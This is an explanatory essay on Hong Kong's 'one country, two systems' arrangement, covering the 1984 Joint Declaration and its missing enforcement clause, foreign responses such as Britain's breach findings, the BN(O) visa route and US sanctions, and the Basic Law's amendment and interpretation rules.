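# Hong Kong's "one country, two systems" as written autonomy without independent enforcement

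## Hong Kong's handover to China and the terms used here

Hong Kong is a city of about 7.5 million people on China's southern coast. Britain ruled it as a colony until 1 July 1997, when it handed the city to the People's Republic of China under the Joint Declaration, a treaty the two governments had signed in 1984. China promised in the treaty to keep Hong Kong's capitalist economy, legal system and way of life unchanged for fifty years, and to let the city run most of its own affairs. China then wrote these promises into its own statute, the Basic Law, which has served as Hong Kong's constitution since the handover. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping named the arrangement "one country, two systems". China kept control of Hong Kong's defence, the power to amend the Basic Law and the final power to interpret it, and since 2020 it has used its powers to remake the city's politics.

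### Three treaties and a lease

Britain acquired Hong Kong in three stages. After the Opium War, the Qing dynasty ceded Hong Kong Island in perpetuity in the Treaty of Nanking of 1842. In 1860 it ceded the southern end of the Kowloon peninsula and Stonecutters Island on the same terms. It then leased Britain the New Territories, which comprise the land north of Kowloon and more than 200 islands, for 99 years from 1 July 1898. The leased land made up 92 per cent of the colony, according to the White Paper in which the UK government (1984) set out the draft Joint Declaration.

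The Communist government that took power in China in 1949 recognised none of these treaties. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Chinese government resumed exercise of sovereignty over Hong Kong*, describes them as unequal treaties that Britain forced on a weak dynasty. The government held that all of Hong Kong was Chinese territory, that negotiation should settle the matter when conditions allowed, and that the existing state of affairs could continue until then. In March 1972 Beijing told the United Nations committee on decolonisation that Hong Kong did not belong on its list of colonial territories. The UN expected the peoples on that list to decide their own future, including whether to become independent, so Beijing was claiming that Hong Kong's people had no such choice.

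In the Chinese view, the lease had no force and its expiry had no special meaning. British ministers knew this. The Foreign Secretary judged in *Hong Kong*, a Foreign and Commonwealth Office paper for a Cabinet committee in March 1979, that Beijing would not necessarily expect the New Territories back when the lease ran out.

The deadline put pressure on Britain because its legal authority over the New Territories rested on the lease. The colonial government leased land there to private holders, but all of those leases were to end three days before the main one, and it had no power to grant longer ones. Mortgages normally ran for fifteen years, so an ordinary home loan taken out after 1982 would outlast the borrower's title to the land. For that reason, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *The Future of Hong Kong* (1980), a secret briefing, named 1982 as the critical year. Britain proposed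 leases with no end date, but China rejected the idea in July 1979. The officials thought this was possibly because the proposal implied that British administration would continue too.

The British government concluded that if it handed back only the leased land, the remaining 8 per cent of Hong Kong could not survive alone. The power stations, the airport and the container port all stood on the leased land.

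### The talks of 1982 to 1984

British prime minister Margaret Thatcher visited Beijing in September 1982. By the Chinese ministry's account, she insisted that the old treaties still held and offered to consider China's claim to sovereignty if Britain could go on administering the city after 1997. Deng answered that "sovereignty is not negotiable". Formal talks began in July 1983 and took 22 rounds. That September, Deng warned that China would announce its own plan for Hong Kong a year later if Britain did not change its position. Within a few months, Britain had dropped its request to keep administering the city.

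The negotiations then turned to how Hong Kong would be governed under Chinese rule. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Britain repeatedly asked China to station no troops in the city, pressed for "maximum" autonomy where China offered "a high degree" of it, and wanted a British commissioner there who would outrank an ordinary consul. China rejected all three requests as infringements of its sovereignty. This is China's account, written to show British bad faith, but the requests are what one would expect from a negotiator worried about enforcement.

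Negotiators initialled the text of the Joint Declaration on 26 September 1984. The UK government then invited the people of Hong Kong to comment on it, but told them there was "no realistic possibility of amending the text". It said that if they rejected the agreement, the city would still return to China, without binding international arrangements and under a plan that China would publish itself. It attributed the lack of other options to Hong Kong's history. Hong Kong had no delegation of its own in the talks, and its governor was part of the British delegation. The two heads of government signed the Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984, and it came into force on 27 May 1985.

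### What "one country, two systems" proposed

Deng set out the idea to Hong Kong business people and politicians in June 1984, in remarks that the Chinese state press later reprinted as *Deng Xiaoping on "one country, two systems"* (2004). He said the mainland would stay socialist. For fifty years, Hong Kong would stay capitalist and keep its legal system "basically unchanged", its status as a free port and its own economic relations with other countries. Beijing would send no officials to govern the city, but it would station troops there for national security and "not to interfere in Hong Kong's internal affairs".

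Deng's condition was that "patriots" make up the main body of Hong Kong's future government. He defined a patriot as someone who respected the Chinese nation, sincerely supported the return of Hong Kong and did not wish to harm its prosperity and stability. Such a person could believe in "capitalism or feudalism or even slavery". Deng also told Hong Kong visitors that year that the central government would have to step in if turmoil broke out. Beijing's defenders can fairly point out that it announced these limits before Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration.

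Deng also intended "one country, two systems" for Taiwan, whose government has consistently rejected it, and China applied it to Macau when Portugal returned that city in 1999. London appointed Hong Kong's governor, and in 1984 the colony's legislature had no elected members, so China was not taking over a democracy.

### The bodies and who appoints them

The following sections often refer to six institutions, three in Beijing and three in Hong Kong. The rules for the Hong Kong bodies come from the National People's Congress' *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (1990) and the election rules Beijing introduced in 2021, and the rules for the Beijing bodies come from China's constitution.

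| Body | What it does | Who chooses its members |
|---|---|---|
| National People's Congress | China's national legislature; enacted the Basic Law | Provinces, special administrative regions and the armed forces elect deputies |
| Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Acts for the Congress between its yearly sessions; holds final interpretation of the Basic Law | The Congress |
| State Council | China's cabinet, under the name "Central People's Government" in the Basic Law | The Congress, on the nomination of China's president and premier |
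| Chief Executive | Heads Hong Kong's government | An Election Committee in Hong Kong selects; the State Council appoints |
| Legislative Council | Makes Hong Kong's own laws | Hong Kong voters, business and professional groups, and the Election Committee |
| Court of Final Appeal | Hong Kong's highest court | The Chief Executive, on the advice of an independent commission and with the Legislative Council's endorsement |

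Hong Kong sends its own deputies to the National People's Congress, but they are a small fraction of its members. Beijing has more influence over Hong Kong's government. The State Council appoints the Chief Executive and, on the Chief Executive's nomination, the principal officials, including the police commissioner. The Legislative Council can impeach a Chief Executive by a two-thirds vote, after which the State Council decides what happens.

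The Legislative Council has 90 seats. Under the 2021 rules, ordinary voters fill 20 of them, business and professional constituencies fill 30, and the 1,500-member Election Committee fills 40. The Basic Law names universal suffrage as the ultimate aim for choosing both the council and the Chief Executive, but sets no date.

On paper, Beijing has the least control over the judges. The commission that recommends them consists of local judges, lawyers and eminent people from other fields, and the government has only to report appointments to the Court of Final Appeal to the Standing Committee for the record. The court may invite judges from other common-law countries to sit on it.

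The formal scheme leaves out the Communist Party. In *Hong Kong* (2026), a critical account, the New York-based campaign group Human Rights Watch argues that real power over the city now runs from a leading group at the top of the Party, through the Hong Kong and Macao Work Office, to Beijing's Liaison Office in the city. Below, "central government" means the authorities in Beijing taken together, including the Party leadership, except where it matters which body acted.

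### Four terms

*Autonomy* is a region's power to run specified affairs itself while it remains part of a larger state. For example, Scotland's parliament runs schools and hospitals in Scotland, while the UK government controls defence and foreign policy.

*Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, usually by requiring the consent of the people the rule protects. Under the United States Constitution, no amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state agrees.

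*Final interpretation* is the power to decide, without appeal, what a legal text means. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has this power over the treaties of the European Union, so member governments cannot appeal its rulings on them.

*Independent enforcement* is enforcement by a body that the party bound by the promise does not control. In 1957, for example, the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep nine black pupils out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower sent federal soldiers to carry out the court order that admitted them.

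A guarantee that is hard to amend still does little for a minority if the minority's opponent decides what the words mean, or if nobody will carry out a ruling in the minority's favour.

### Chronology, 1984 to 2026

- 19 December 1984: Britain and China sign the Joint Declaration.
- 4 April 1990: the National People's Congress adopts the Basic Law.
- 1 July 1997: China takes over Hong Kong and the Basic Law comes into effect.
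- June 1999: the Standing Committee interprets the Basic Law for the first time, overriding part of a Court of Final Appeal ruling.
- 1 July 2003: about half a million people march against a national security bill, which the government then shelves.
- September 2014: protesters occupy main roads to demand a free choice of Chief Executive.
- June 2019: mass protests begin over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China.
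- 30 June 2020: the Standing Committee makes a national security law for Hong Kong (the 2020 security law).
- March 2021: the Standing Committee rewrites the city's election rules.
- March 2024: the Legislative Council passes the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance (the 2024 security ordinance).
- December 2025: a court convicts the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai of national security and sedition offences.
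- 9 February 2026: the court sentences Lai.
- 5 November 2026: the High Court sentences the activist Joshua Wong to ten years in prison for conspiring to collude with foreign forces.

These dates are largely undisputed, but almost everything else about the entries after 2019 is contested. Hong Kong's security secretary, Chris Tang, responded to Joshua Wong's sentence by blaming Wong and an exiled colleague for fuelling a "colour revolution" in 2019, meaning a foreign-backed attempt to bring down a government, according to The Standard's *Chris Tang strongly condemns foreign attacks after Joshua Wong's 10-year sentence* (2026). Beijing says the 2020 law restored order and affects very few people, according to The Rio Times' *Hong Kong Jails Joshua Wong for 10 Years* (2026). Human Rights Watch says the security system has erased rights the city had long enjoyed. The European Union's yearly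 report on Hong Kong found that autonomy and freedoms were still deteriorating in 2025, when the last opposition parties disbanded, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of deepening erosion of rights in Hong Kong*. The report also described the city as the world's third-largest financial centre.

### The question

In 1984, people in Hong Kong asked why they should believe a fifty-year promise. Deng gave an unusually frank answer in his June remarks, saying that it depended on whether the policy was correct: "If it is not, it will change; otherwise it won't." He added that there was little point in talking at all if people had no faith in the Chinese government. His remarks on the day of signing were published as *China Will Always Keep Its Promises* (1984). In his *Speech At A Meeting With the Members of the Committee* (1987), he told the drafters of the Basic Law that their text should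 guarantee the formula's success. That text was to be a Chinese statute, which the Chinese legislature could amend and its Standing Committee could interpret.

British officials largely understood that China's assurances depended more on the leader's word than on the written agreement. Thatcher's speaking cards for her talk with Deng on the day of signing, *Meeting with Deng Xiaoping* (1984), include a remark from the governor's advisers in Hong Kong that the best reassurance would be for Deng to live until at least 1997. The remark was a compliment to Deng, who was eighty, but it also fairly described how the Chinese system worked. He died in February 1997, four months before the handover.

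Beijing gave Hong Kong a written guarantee of autonomy, and it also interprets that guarantee and commands the force behind it. For more than twenty years after the handover, Hong Kong had its own courts, a critical press and some very large demonstrations, although no outside body could have compelled Beijing to allow them. This suggests that the guarantee was worth something in those years, even if it looks worthless after 2020.

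## The Joint Declaration of 1984 and what outside governments could do about it

Of the texts that promised Hong Kong autonomy, the Joint Declaration is the only one that China could not lawfully change by itself. Because it is a treaty with Britain, Britain could object as a party if China violated it, but the treaty gave Britain very little recourse beyond objecting.

### What China promised

In paragraph 3 of the Joint Declaration, China set out its policies for Hong Kong under twelve points. Some repeated what Deng had told visitors from the city that June about the legal system and the free port. Beijing would run only foreign affairs and defence. Hong Kong's courts would hear final appeals, which then went to the Privy Council in London. The law would protect freedoms of speech, the press, assembly, association and strike. The city would keep its convertible currency and its tax revenue,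 and its own government would maintain public order. Under the twelfth point, the National People's Congress would write these policies into a Basic Law, and they would "remain unchanged for 50 years", meaning until 30 June 2047.

China set out the same policies at much greater length, and in places very specifically, in Annex I of the *Joint Declaration* (Refworld). A judge could lose office only for misbehaviour or inability to do the job, and only if a tribunal of at least three local judges recommended it. A Hong Kong prosecuting authority would control criminal cases "free from any interference". Beijing would impose no exchange controls. The city would keep its own registers of ships and aircraft, and its government would go on paying the pensions of retired colonial civil servants wherever they lived.

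China promised much less about elections. Neither paragraph 3 nor Annex I contains the words "universal suffrage", which appear only in the later Basic Law. In Annex I China agreed only that the legislature would be "constituted by elections", that the executive would be accountable to it, and that Beijing would appoint a Chief Executive chosen through local elections or consultations. A council in which ordinary voters fill 20 of 90 seats still meets the first condition, read literally. The case that China has broken the treaty is therefore stronger on freedom of speech, the courts and public order than on democracy.

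### The paragraphs that make it binding

Despite its title, the Joint Declaration contains an agreement as well as declarations. In most of the text the two governments speak separately. China declares its policies, and Britain declares that it will restore Hong Kong to China. In paragraph 7, however, both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations and the Annexes". Paragraph 8 makes the treaty subject to ratification and the main text and annexes equally binding. Britain reads paragraph 7 as turning China's statement of policy into an obligation owed to Britain.

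The two governments brought the treaty into force in May 1985 (UK Government, *Joint Declaration*, 1985) and registered it with the United Nations on 12 June (Hong Kong Yearbook, *Joint Declaration*). Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Registration is evidence that both governments regarded the text as a treaty, because a government that saw it as a mere announcement of its own policy would have had no reason to register it. However, registration does not make an agreement binding, and the UN does not check whether the parties keep it.

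The people of Hong Kong were not a party to the Joint Declaration, although its promises concerned them. They also could not sue on it in Hong Kong's courts, because courts in the English tradition do not enforce a treaty until a legislature has made it domestic law. For Hong Kong, that domestic law is the Basic Law, which China wrote.

### The Joint Liaison Group and the missing enforcement clause

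The treaty set up one joint body for its implementation, the Sino-British Joint Liaison Group. According to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau, the group's main functions were to consult on how the two governments carried out the treaty and to discuss the 1997 transfer of government. In Annex II the governments called it "an organ for liaison and not an organ of power" and said it would have no supervisory role over Hong Kong's administration. Its members had to refer disagreements to the two governments to settle by consultation. The group closed on 1 January 2000, as the annex had scheduled, with more than 47 of the 50 years covered by the treaty's promises still to run.

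That referral back to the governments is the treaty's only procedure for disputes. The treaty provides for no court, arbitrator or inspector, no duty to report and no penalty. It specifies who would run the shipping register but not what would happen if China broke its promises. China had refused even a British commissioner in the city, so it is very unlikely to have accepted an arbitrator.

Britain had to carry out its side of the treaty first, which further weakened its position. When one party commits a serious breach, the other may normally suspend its own obligations. Britain's obligation was to hand over Hong Kong, and it did so on the first day of the fifty years in which China was to keep its promises. Before 1997 Britain still governed the city and China wanted a smooth transfer, so each side had something the other needed. Afterwards Britain had nothing left to withhold under the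 treaty.

### Why Britain could not take China to court

The International Court of Justice can settle a legal dispute between states only if both consent. They can agree to send it a particular dispute, sign a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the court, or each make a standing declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in advance. The Joint Declaration contains no such clause. Britain has made a standing declaration, with exceptions. China has none, since the People's Republic disowned the Nationalist government's 1946 declaration in 1972. China has also generally opted out of the clauses in human rights treaties that send disputes to the court.

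Britain would therefore have needed China's permission to sue China. Even if Britain had won, enforcing the judgment would have been a problem, because that is up to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. Such an opinion is not binding but carries some authority. Mauritius used this route against Britain over the Chagos Islands, and in 2019 the court concluded that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first rejected the opinion but in 2025 signed a treaty to hand over sovereignty, so a non-binding opinion can matter.

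Hong Kong's supporters would have struggled to pass a British resolution in the UN General Assembly. At the UN Human Rights Council on 30 June 2020, the day China passed the national security law, 27 states criticised China's policy and 53 supported it. Those states were not the full UN membership, so the count is only a rough guide to how the Assembly would have voted.

### Whether the treaty still applies

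China began to deny that the treaty still had force well before 2020. In late 2014, during the street occupations over how the Chief Executive would be chosen, China refused a group of British MPs entry to Hong Kong. Its embassy told them that the Joint Declaration had covered only the period up to the handover. On 30 June 2017, the day before the twentieth anniversary of Chinese rule, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lu Kang called the declaration a "historical document" that no longer had practical significance and did not bind the central government in its management of the city. Britain answered that the treaty was as valid as when it was signed.

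Chinese and Hong Kong officials have lately rested their case on a narrower argument. The treaty is essentially about China's resumption of sovereignty and gives Britain no right to interfere in the city's affairs, according to the Chinese Embassy in the UK's *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026). The city's own government, in the Hong Kong SAR Government's *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026), adds that Britain has "no sovereignty, jurisdiction or right of supervision" there. (SAR stands for special administrative region, Hong Kong's formal status.)

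China has the stronger argument on whether Britain may supervise Hong Kong. Under paragraph 4 of the Joint Declaration, Britain's responsibility for the city ended on 30 June 1997. The liaison group never had a supervisory role, and no clause lets Britain inspect anything or veto a Chinese decision.

The claim that the treaty has lapsed is much weaker. China's promises in paragraph 3 concern how it would treat Hong Kong for fifty years after it took over, so they could not have expired at the handover. International lawyers who have addressed the point mostly agree with Britain that the treaty binds China until 2047, under the ordinary rule that states must perform a treaty in good faith for as long as it is in force.

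The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China has joined, bars a state from using its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China therefore cannot defend a breach of the Joint Declaration by saying, as its London embassy did in October 2026 according to Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe* (2026), that the Chinese constitution and the Basic Law now supply Hong Kong's legal framework. A party also does not need a right of supervision to say that the other side has broken an agreement.

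Since no court has jurisdiction over the dispute, no one can force either government to change its position. China can go on treating a treaty that is still in force as if it had lapsed, and it will face only the consequences that other governments choose to impose.

### Britain's findings of breach

The treaty did not provide for a monitor, so Britain set up its own. Since July 1997 the Foreign Secretary has reported to Parliament every six months on how China is implementing the treaty, according to the UK Government's *Six-monthly reports on Hong Kong*. Britain did not formally accuse China of breaking the treaty for almost two decades, but then did so four times in just over five years.

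| Date | What Britain objected to | What it declared |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | The removal of Lee Bo, a Hong Kong bookseller with a British passport, to the mainland | A serious breach |
| 1 July 2020 | The 2020 security law | A clear and serious breach |
| 12 November 2020 | The expulsion of four elected opposition legislators after a Standing Committee decision | A breach |
| 13 March 2021 | Beijing's decision to rewrite the election rules | A breach, and a state of ongoing non-compliance |

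A Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, repeated the last finding on 6 November 2026 in a written answer, *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (UK Parliament, 2026). The newest six-monthly report, published on 22 October 2026, covers January to June. According to Infobae, Britain used it to criticise the widening use of security legislation and new police powers, in force since March, to demand device passwords, restrict travel and seize property.

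The previous report, the UK Government's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), published in March, shows how the series is useful. It follows the headings of Annex I, so readers can compare what China promised with what happened in the half-year. It counts 69 national security arrests in 2025, although officials had given assurances that the law would affect only a handful of people. It also records events that suggest control is not total. A jury acquitted all seven defendants in a terrorism trial, and the Legislative Council voted down a government bill on same-sex partnerships.

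In *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*, the campaign group Hong Kong Watch called it concerning that the UK government still credited the city with a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial affairs. This finding also makes the rest of the government's report easier to believe, because a government trying to smear China would be unlikely to include it.

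China rejects both the findings of Britain's reports on Hong Kong and the practice of publishing them. After the October 2026 report, its embassy lodged a diplomatic protest and told Britain to drop its colonial mentality and stop the series, according to RTP's *China acusa Reino Unido de ingerência devido a relatório sobre Hong Kong*. The Hong Kong SAR Government responded that every state makes security laws, that Britain has at least 14, and that British police had arrested nearly 4,000 people under security and counter-terrorism laws by June 2026, most of them demonstrators who supported a banned organisation.

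The British arrests have no bearing on whether China broke the treaty, because Britain never promised China anything about policing demonstrations in London. The arrests are still fair to criticize, and they weaken Britain's standing to lecture others.

Britain's reports have given Parliament and foreign courts a chronological record and kept the treaty in diplomatic use. When the High Court sentenced Joshua Wong in November 2026, ten foreign ministries, including those of Japan, Germany and the United States, urged China to honour the rights it had guaranteed in the Joint Declaration, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statement on the sentencing of Joshua Wong*.

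It is much harder to find a report or protest that changed what Hong Kong's authorities did. The British prime minister raised the case of Jimmy Lai, a British citizen, with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in January 2026. A Hong Kong court sentenced Lai to 20 years in prison on 9 February.

### The visa route for British Nationals (Overseas)

Britain's most consequential response was to open a visa route for people who wanted to leave Hong Kong. Before the 1997 handover, it had created a status called British National (Overseas) for residents who would lose their colonial nationality. Holders could travel on a British passport but had no right to live in Britain. The visa route, which opened on 31 January 2021, let them and their close family live, work and study in Britain and apply to settle after five years. The British government estimated at the time that about 2.9 million people in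 Hong Kong held the status.

By the end of 2024 the Home Office had granted well over 200,000 of these visas, and more than 150,000 people, about 2 per cent of Hong Kong's population, had moved. The rules at first suited the protest movement badly, because nobody born after the handover could hold the status. A 21-year-old who had marched in 2019 could come only as part of a parent's household. In November 2022 Britain let adult children of status holders apply by themselves.

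Britain kept the five-year path to settlement for this group when it toughened the rules for other migrants in late 2025, and it widened the route again after Lai's sentence, according to the UK Government.

China's legal objection to the visa route deserves more attention than it usually gets in Britain. When the two governments signed the Joint Declaration, they exchanged memoranda on nationality. Britain wrote in its memorandum that the new status would let people go on using British passports "without conferring the right of abode in the United Kingdom". China says the visa route breaks that undertaking. Britain answers that the memoranda are not part of the treaty and that a visa with a path to settlement is not a right of abode. Britain is probably right on the wording, although the route does give people most of what the memorandum withheld. Britain justifies the route by arguing that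 China had already broken the Joint Declaration.

China and Hong Kong stopped recognising the passport on the day the route opened. Few people found it harder to leave, because residents can pass through Hong Kong's border controls with a local identity card. The measure did make it harder for emigrants to withdraw their pensions. Hong Kong workers may withdraw their compulsory pension savings early if they leave for good, but the authorities no longer accept the British passport or the related visa as proof that they have left.

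The visa changed the lives of those who used it, but its effect on the city is less clear. Hong Kong recorded a net outflow of about 113,000 residents in the year to mid-2022, but strict quarantine rules were also driving people away, and the population later recovered as the government admitted new workers, most of them from the mainland. The visa probably also helped Beijing, because many of the people most likely to oppose it left.

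### American trade status and sanctions

The United States had a means of pressure that Britain lacked. Under a 1992 law, it treated Hong Kong separately from the mainland in trade, export controls and other matters, as long as the city remained sufficiently autonomous. On 14 July 2020 President Trump signed an order declaring that it no longer was. The United States ended easier export licensing for sensitive technology, suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong and required goods made there to carry the label "China".

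The economic damage was small at first. Hong Kong's economy relies mainly on finance and on re-exporting goods made elsewhere, and its own products sold to the United States made up less than 0.1 per cent of its exports. Washington did not take the steps that would have hurt most, such as restricting the banks' access to US dollars.

Hong Kong's government then took the United States to the World Trade Organization over the labels. It could do so because China had promised in the Joint Declaration that the city would remain a separate customs territory, and Hong Kong is a WTO member in its own right. In December 2022 a WTO panel ruled for Hong Kong and rejected the American national security defence. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges because Washington had blocked their appointment for years, so the ruling had no effect. Hong Kong's government could not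 enforce the result even though it had a tribunal with jurisdiction over the other side, which Britain never had in its disputes with China over the Joint Declaration.

The United States also sanctioned individuals. On 7 August 2020 the Treasury froze any American assets of eleven officials and barred Americans from dealing with them. The list included Chief Executive Carrie Lam, security secretary John Lee and police commissioner Chris Tang. Within days China retaliated with sanctions on eleven Americans, including the senators Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz. Hong Kong's monetary authority told banks that foreign sanctions had no legal status in the city. The United States added the 14 vice-chairs of the Standing Committee to its list that December and six more officials in March 2025.

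Banks still took the American sanctions list seriously, because a bank that loses access to dollars can hardly operate. Lam said in November 2020 that she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home because the government paid her salary in cash. The sanctions hurt her even in Hong Kong, where her own government had declared them void.

The sanctions do not seem to have deterred anyone from carrying out Beijing's policy. After being sanctioned, John Lee became Chief Executive in 2022 as the only candidate, and Chris Tang became security secretary. Three months after Washington sanctioned the Standing Committee's vice-chairs, the committee rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. Being sanctioned may even have helped ambitious officials prove their loyalty.

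Britain used the same tools more sparingly. It suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong on 20 July 2020 and extended its arms embargo to the city, but in the five years after the security law it sanctioned no official over Hong Kong. Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand also suspended their extradition agreements, and Hong Kong responded in kind. The suspensions had a lasting effect because they closed the ordinary legal route for Hong Kong to seek the return of activists living in those countries.

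American criticism and Hong Kong's replies have continued. In *Govt firmly rejects US report* (November 2026), the Hong Kong SAR Government condemned a congressional commission's findings as slander, described Hong Kong matters as purely China's internal affairs and pointed to the United States' own security laws.

### What UN bodies found

The Joint Declaration indirectly provided for one international monitor, the UN Human Rights Committee, which is a panel of independent experts. Britain had extended the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to Hong Kong in 1976, and China agreed in Annex I that the covenant would remain in force there. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so the committee reviews Hong Kong but cannot review the mainland.

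In July 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee called on Hong Kong to repeal the 2020 security law and to stop applying it in the meantime. The city's government rejected the criticism as unfair and said that the law had restored stability. As the government points out, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions on some rights for the sake of national security, but it requires them to be necessary. The committee, whose job is to interpret that requirement, had considered the government's defence and found the law too broad.

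The committee cannot order a government to do anything. It also cannot hear complaints from Hong Kong residents. Britain never accepted the separate protocol that allows individual complaints, so China had no commitment under it to continue.

Other UN experts have acted case by case, with no better result. In 2024 the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention found Lai's imprisonment arbitrary and called for his release. On 24 July 2025 nine UN working groups and special rapporteurs wrote to China about a reported surge in rights violations against Hong Kong activists abroad. The next day Hong Kong's police issued warrants, no doubt prepared earlier, for 15 more activists overseas, three of whom lived in Britain, as the UK Government records.

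### Effects inside Hong Kong

None of these measures led Beijing or the Hong Kong government to withdraw a security law or restore an elected seat. The Legislative Council passed the 2024 security ordinance after four years of foreign protest, and the police gained further powers in 2026.

On a more hopeful reading, outside pressure protected some of Hong Kong's arrangements by making it economically damaging for China to interfere with them. One episode supports this. In June 2021 China passed a law that allowed it to punish companies for complying with foreign sanctions. The Standing Committee was expected to extend the law to Hong Kong that August, but postponed the decision after banks and investors worried about having to choose between American and Chinese law. Hong Kong's currency, customs status and free movement of capital have also survived, as China promised in the treaty.

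But China has its own reasons, apart from the treaty, to want a working financial centre. Its restraint in 2021 looks more like concern for the banks than respect for the Joint Declaration. China had made equally clear promises on speech, assembly and the press, but had less to lose by breaking them. When it did, foreign governments recorded the breach and gave refuge to some of the people affected.

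## Who could change the Basic Law and the election rules

Hong Kong's people could sue under the Basic Law, which they could not do under the Joint Declaration, but the National People's Congress kept the power to amend the Basic Law. How well it protected them therefore depended on how strictly Beijing had limited its own ability to change it.

### Drafting and main guarantees

The National People's Congress set up a drafting committee in April 1985, with 36 members from the mainland and 23 from Hong Kong. About half of the Hong Kong members had business ties. The committee published drafts in April 1988 and February 1989 and invited comments from the Hong Kong public on each for at least five months, according to the Basic Law Bulletin's *The Role of the National People's Congress under the Basic Law* (2025), published by the city's Department of Justice.

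Only two of the drafters, the barrister Martin Lee and the teachers' union leader Szeto Wah, came from the city's young democracy movement. Both suspended their work after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and Beijing expelled them from the committee that October. The Congress adopted the law on 4 April 1990. Hong Kong held no referendum on it, and the Congress did not need the approval of the city's legislature.

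Six articles of the Basic Law contain most of what China promised about autonomy:

- Article 2 authorises Hong Kong to exercise "a high degree of autonomy", with its own executive, legislative and judicial power, including the final say in court cases.
- Article 5 keeps the socialist system out of Hong Kong and leaves its capitalist system and way of life unchanged for 50 years.
- Article 8 keeps the common law and other existing laws in force, unless they conflict with the Basic Law or Hong Kong's legislature amends them.
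- Article 12 makes Hong Kong a "local administrative region" directly under the central government, so no province stands between them.
- Article 22 bars central government departments, provinces and cities from interfering in the affairs that Hong Kong runs on its own.
- Article 39 keeps the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in force in Hong Kong and forbids any restriction of rights that contravenes it.

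These guarantees depend on where the line is drawn between Hong Kong's affairs and Beijing's. In April 2020, the central government's Liaison Office condemned opposition legislators for delaying the election of a committee chair. The legislators replied that this was interference forbidden by Article 22. The Liaison Office said Article 22 did not apply to it, because the central authorities had set it up specifically to handle Hong Kong and it was not an ordinary department. If that is right, Article 22 binds ordinary departments such as the transport ministry, but not the office that handles Beijing's daily dealings with Hong Kong.

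### Article 159

Under Article 159, which HKU Libraries' *Textual History* reproduces in Chinese and English, only the National People's Congress can amend the Basic Law. The Standing Committee, the State Council and Hong Kong itself may propose amendments. A proposal from Hong Kong has to go through these steps:

1. Three parties in Hong Kong consent: two-thirds of the city's deputies to the Congress (24 of 36), two-thirds of all members of the Legislative Council (60 of 90) and the Chief Executive.
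2. The city's deputies submit the proposal to the Congress.
3. The Committee for the Basic Law, an advisory body under the Standing Committee, studies it and gives its views.
4. The Congress votes.

A proposal from the Standing Committee or the State Council starts at the third step. Nobody in Hong Kong has to consent to it. The city's 36 deputies can vote against it, but the Congress has almost 3,000 members.

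The amendment rules are close to the reverse of entrenchment. Hong Kong needs broad agreement at home just to propose a change to the Basic Law, and the National People's Congress can still refuse it. Beijing can change the text without asking Hong Kong. The first of the three local consents, that of Hong Kong's deputies to the Congress, also favours Beijing, because the people who choose those deputies overwhelmingly support the central government.

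Article 159 does limit Beijing in one respect, by barring any amendment that contravenes China's "established basic policies" regarding Hong Kong. According to the preamble of the Basic Law, China set out those policies in the Joint Declaration, so the clause ties the Basic Law to that treaty. Read literally, it means that the Congress could not, for example, abolish the city's courts or its separate currency before 2047.

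No court can enforce the clause that limits amendments, because no Chinese court can overrule the Congress. Germany's constitution also puts some principles beyond amendment, but its Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates them. In China, the Standing Committee supervises the enforcement of the constitution, but its members come from the Congress and answer to it. The Committee for the Basic Law can only advise. If the Congress passed an amendment that seemed to break the clause, the Congress itself or its Standing Committee would decide whether it did.

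As of December 2025, the Congress had never amended the Basic Law, according to the Basic Law Bulletin, which says the law cannot be amended "lightly". That covers only the main text; the Standing Committee replaced two of the three annexes in 2021. The articles, unchanged since 1990, give residents and judges something stable to argue from, but Beijing has had little need to amend them because it has several easier ways to change what happens in Hong Kong.

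### Changing the rules without an amendment

The Standing Committee can apply national laws to Hong Kong by adding them to Annex III of the Basic Law. Under Article 18, no other national laws apply in the city. The Standing Committee must first consult its Committee for the Basic Law and the Hong Kong government, but neither can veto an addition. Annex III may contain only laws on defence, foreign affairs and "other matters outside the limits of the autonomy" of Hong Kong. By December 2025 it held 14 laws, most on matters such as the national flag, nationality and the military garrison.

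Hong Kong can apply a listed law in two ways. Its legislature can pass a local version, as it did for the national anthem law in 2020, after long resistance from the opposition. The Standing Committee had listed that law in 2017. Alternatively, the Chief Executive can proclaim the law without the legislature, as happened with the 2020 security law. Again, the Standing Committee decides whether a subject lies outside Hong Kong's autonomy.

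Article 18 also lets the central government order national laws to apply in Hong Kong, without adding them to the annex, if the Standing Committee declares war or decides that turmoil there endangers national security and is beyond the local government's control. The central government did not use this power even during the 2019 protests.

Under Article 17, the Standing Committee can also return a law that Hong Kong's legislature has passed if it considers that the law conflicts with the Basic Law on matters that concern Beijing. A returned law becomes invalid immediately. The Standing Committee appears never to have used this power.

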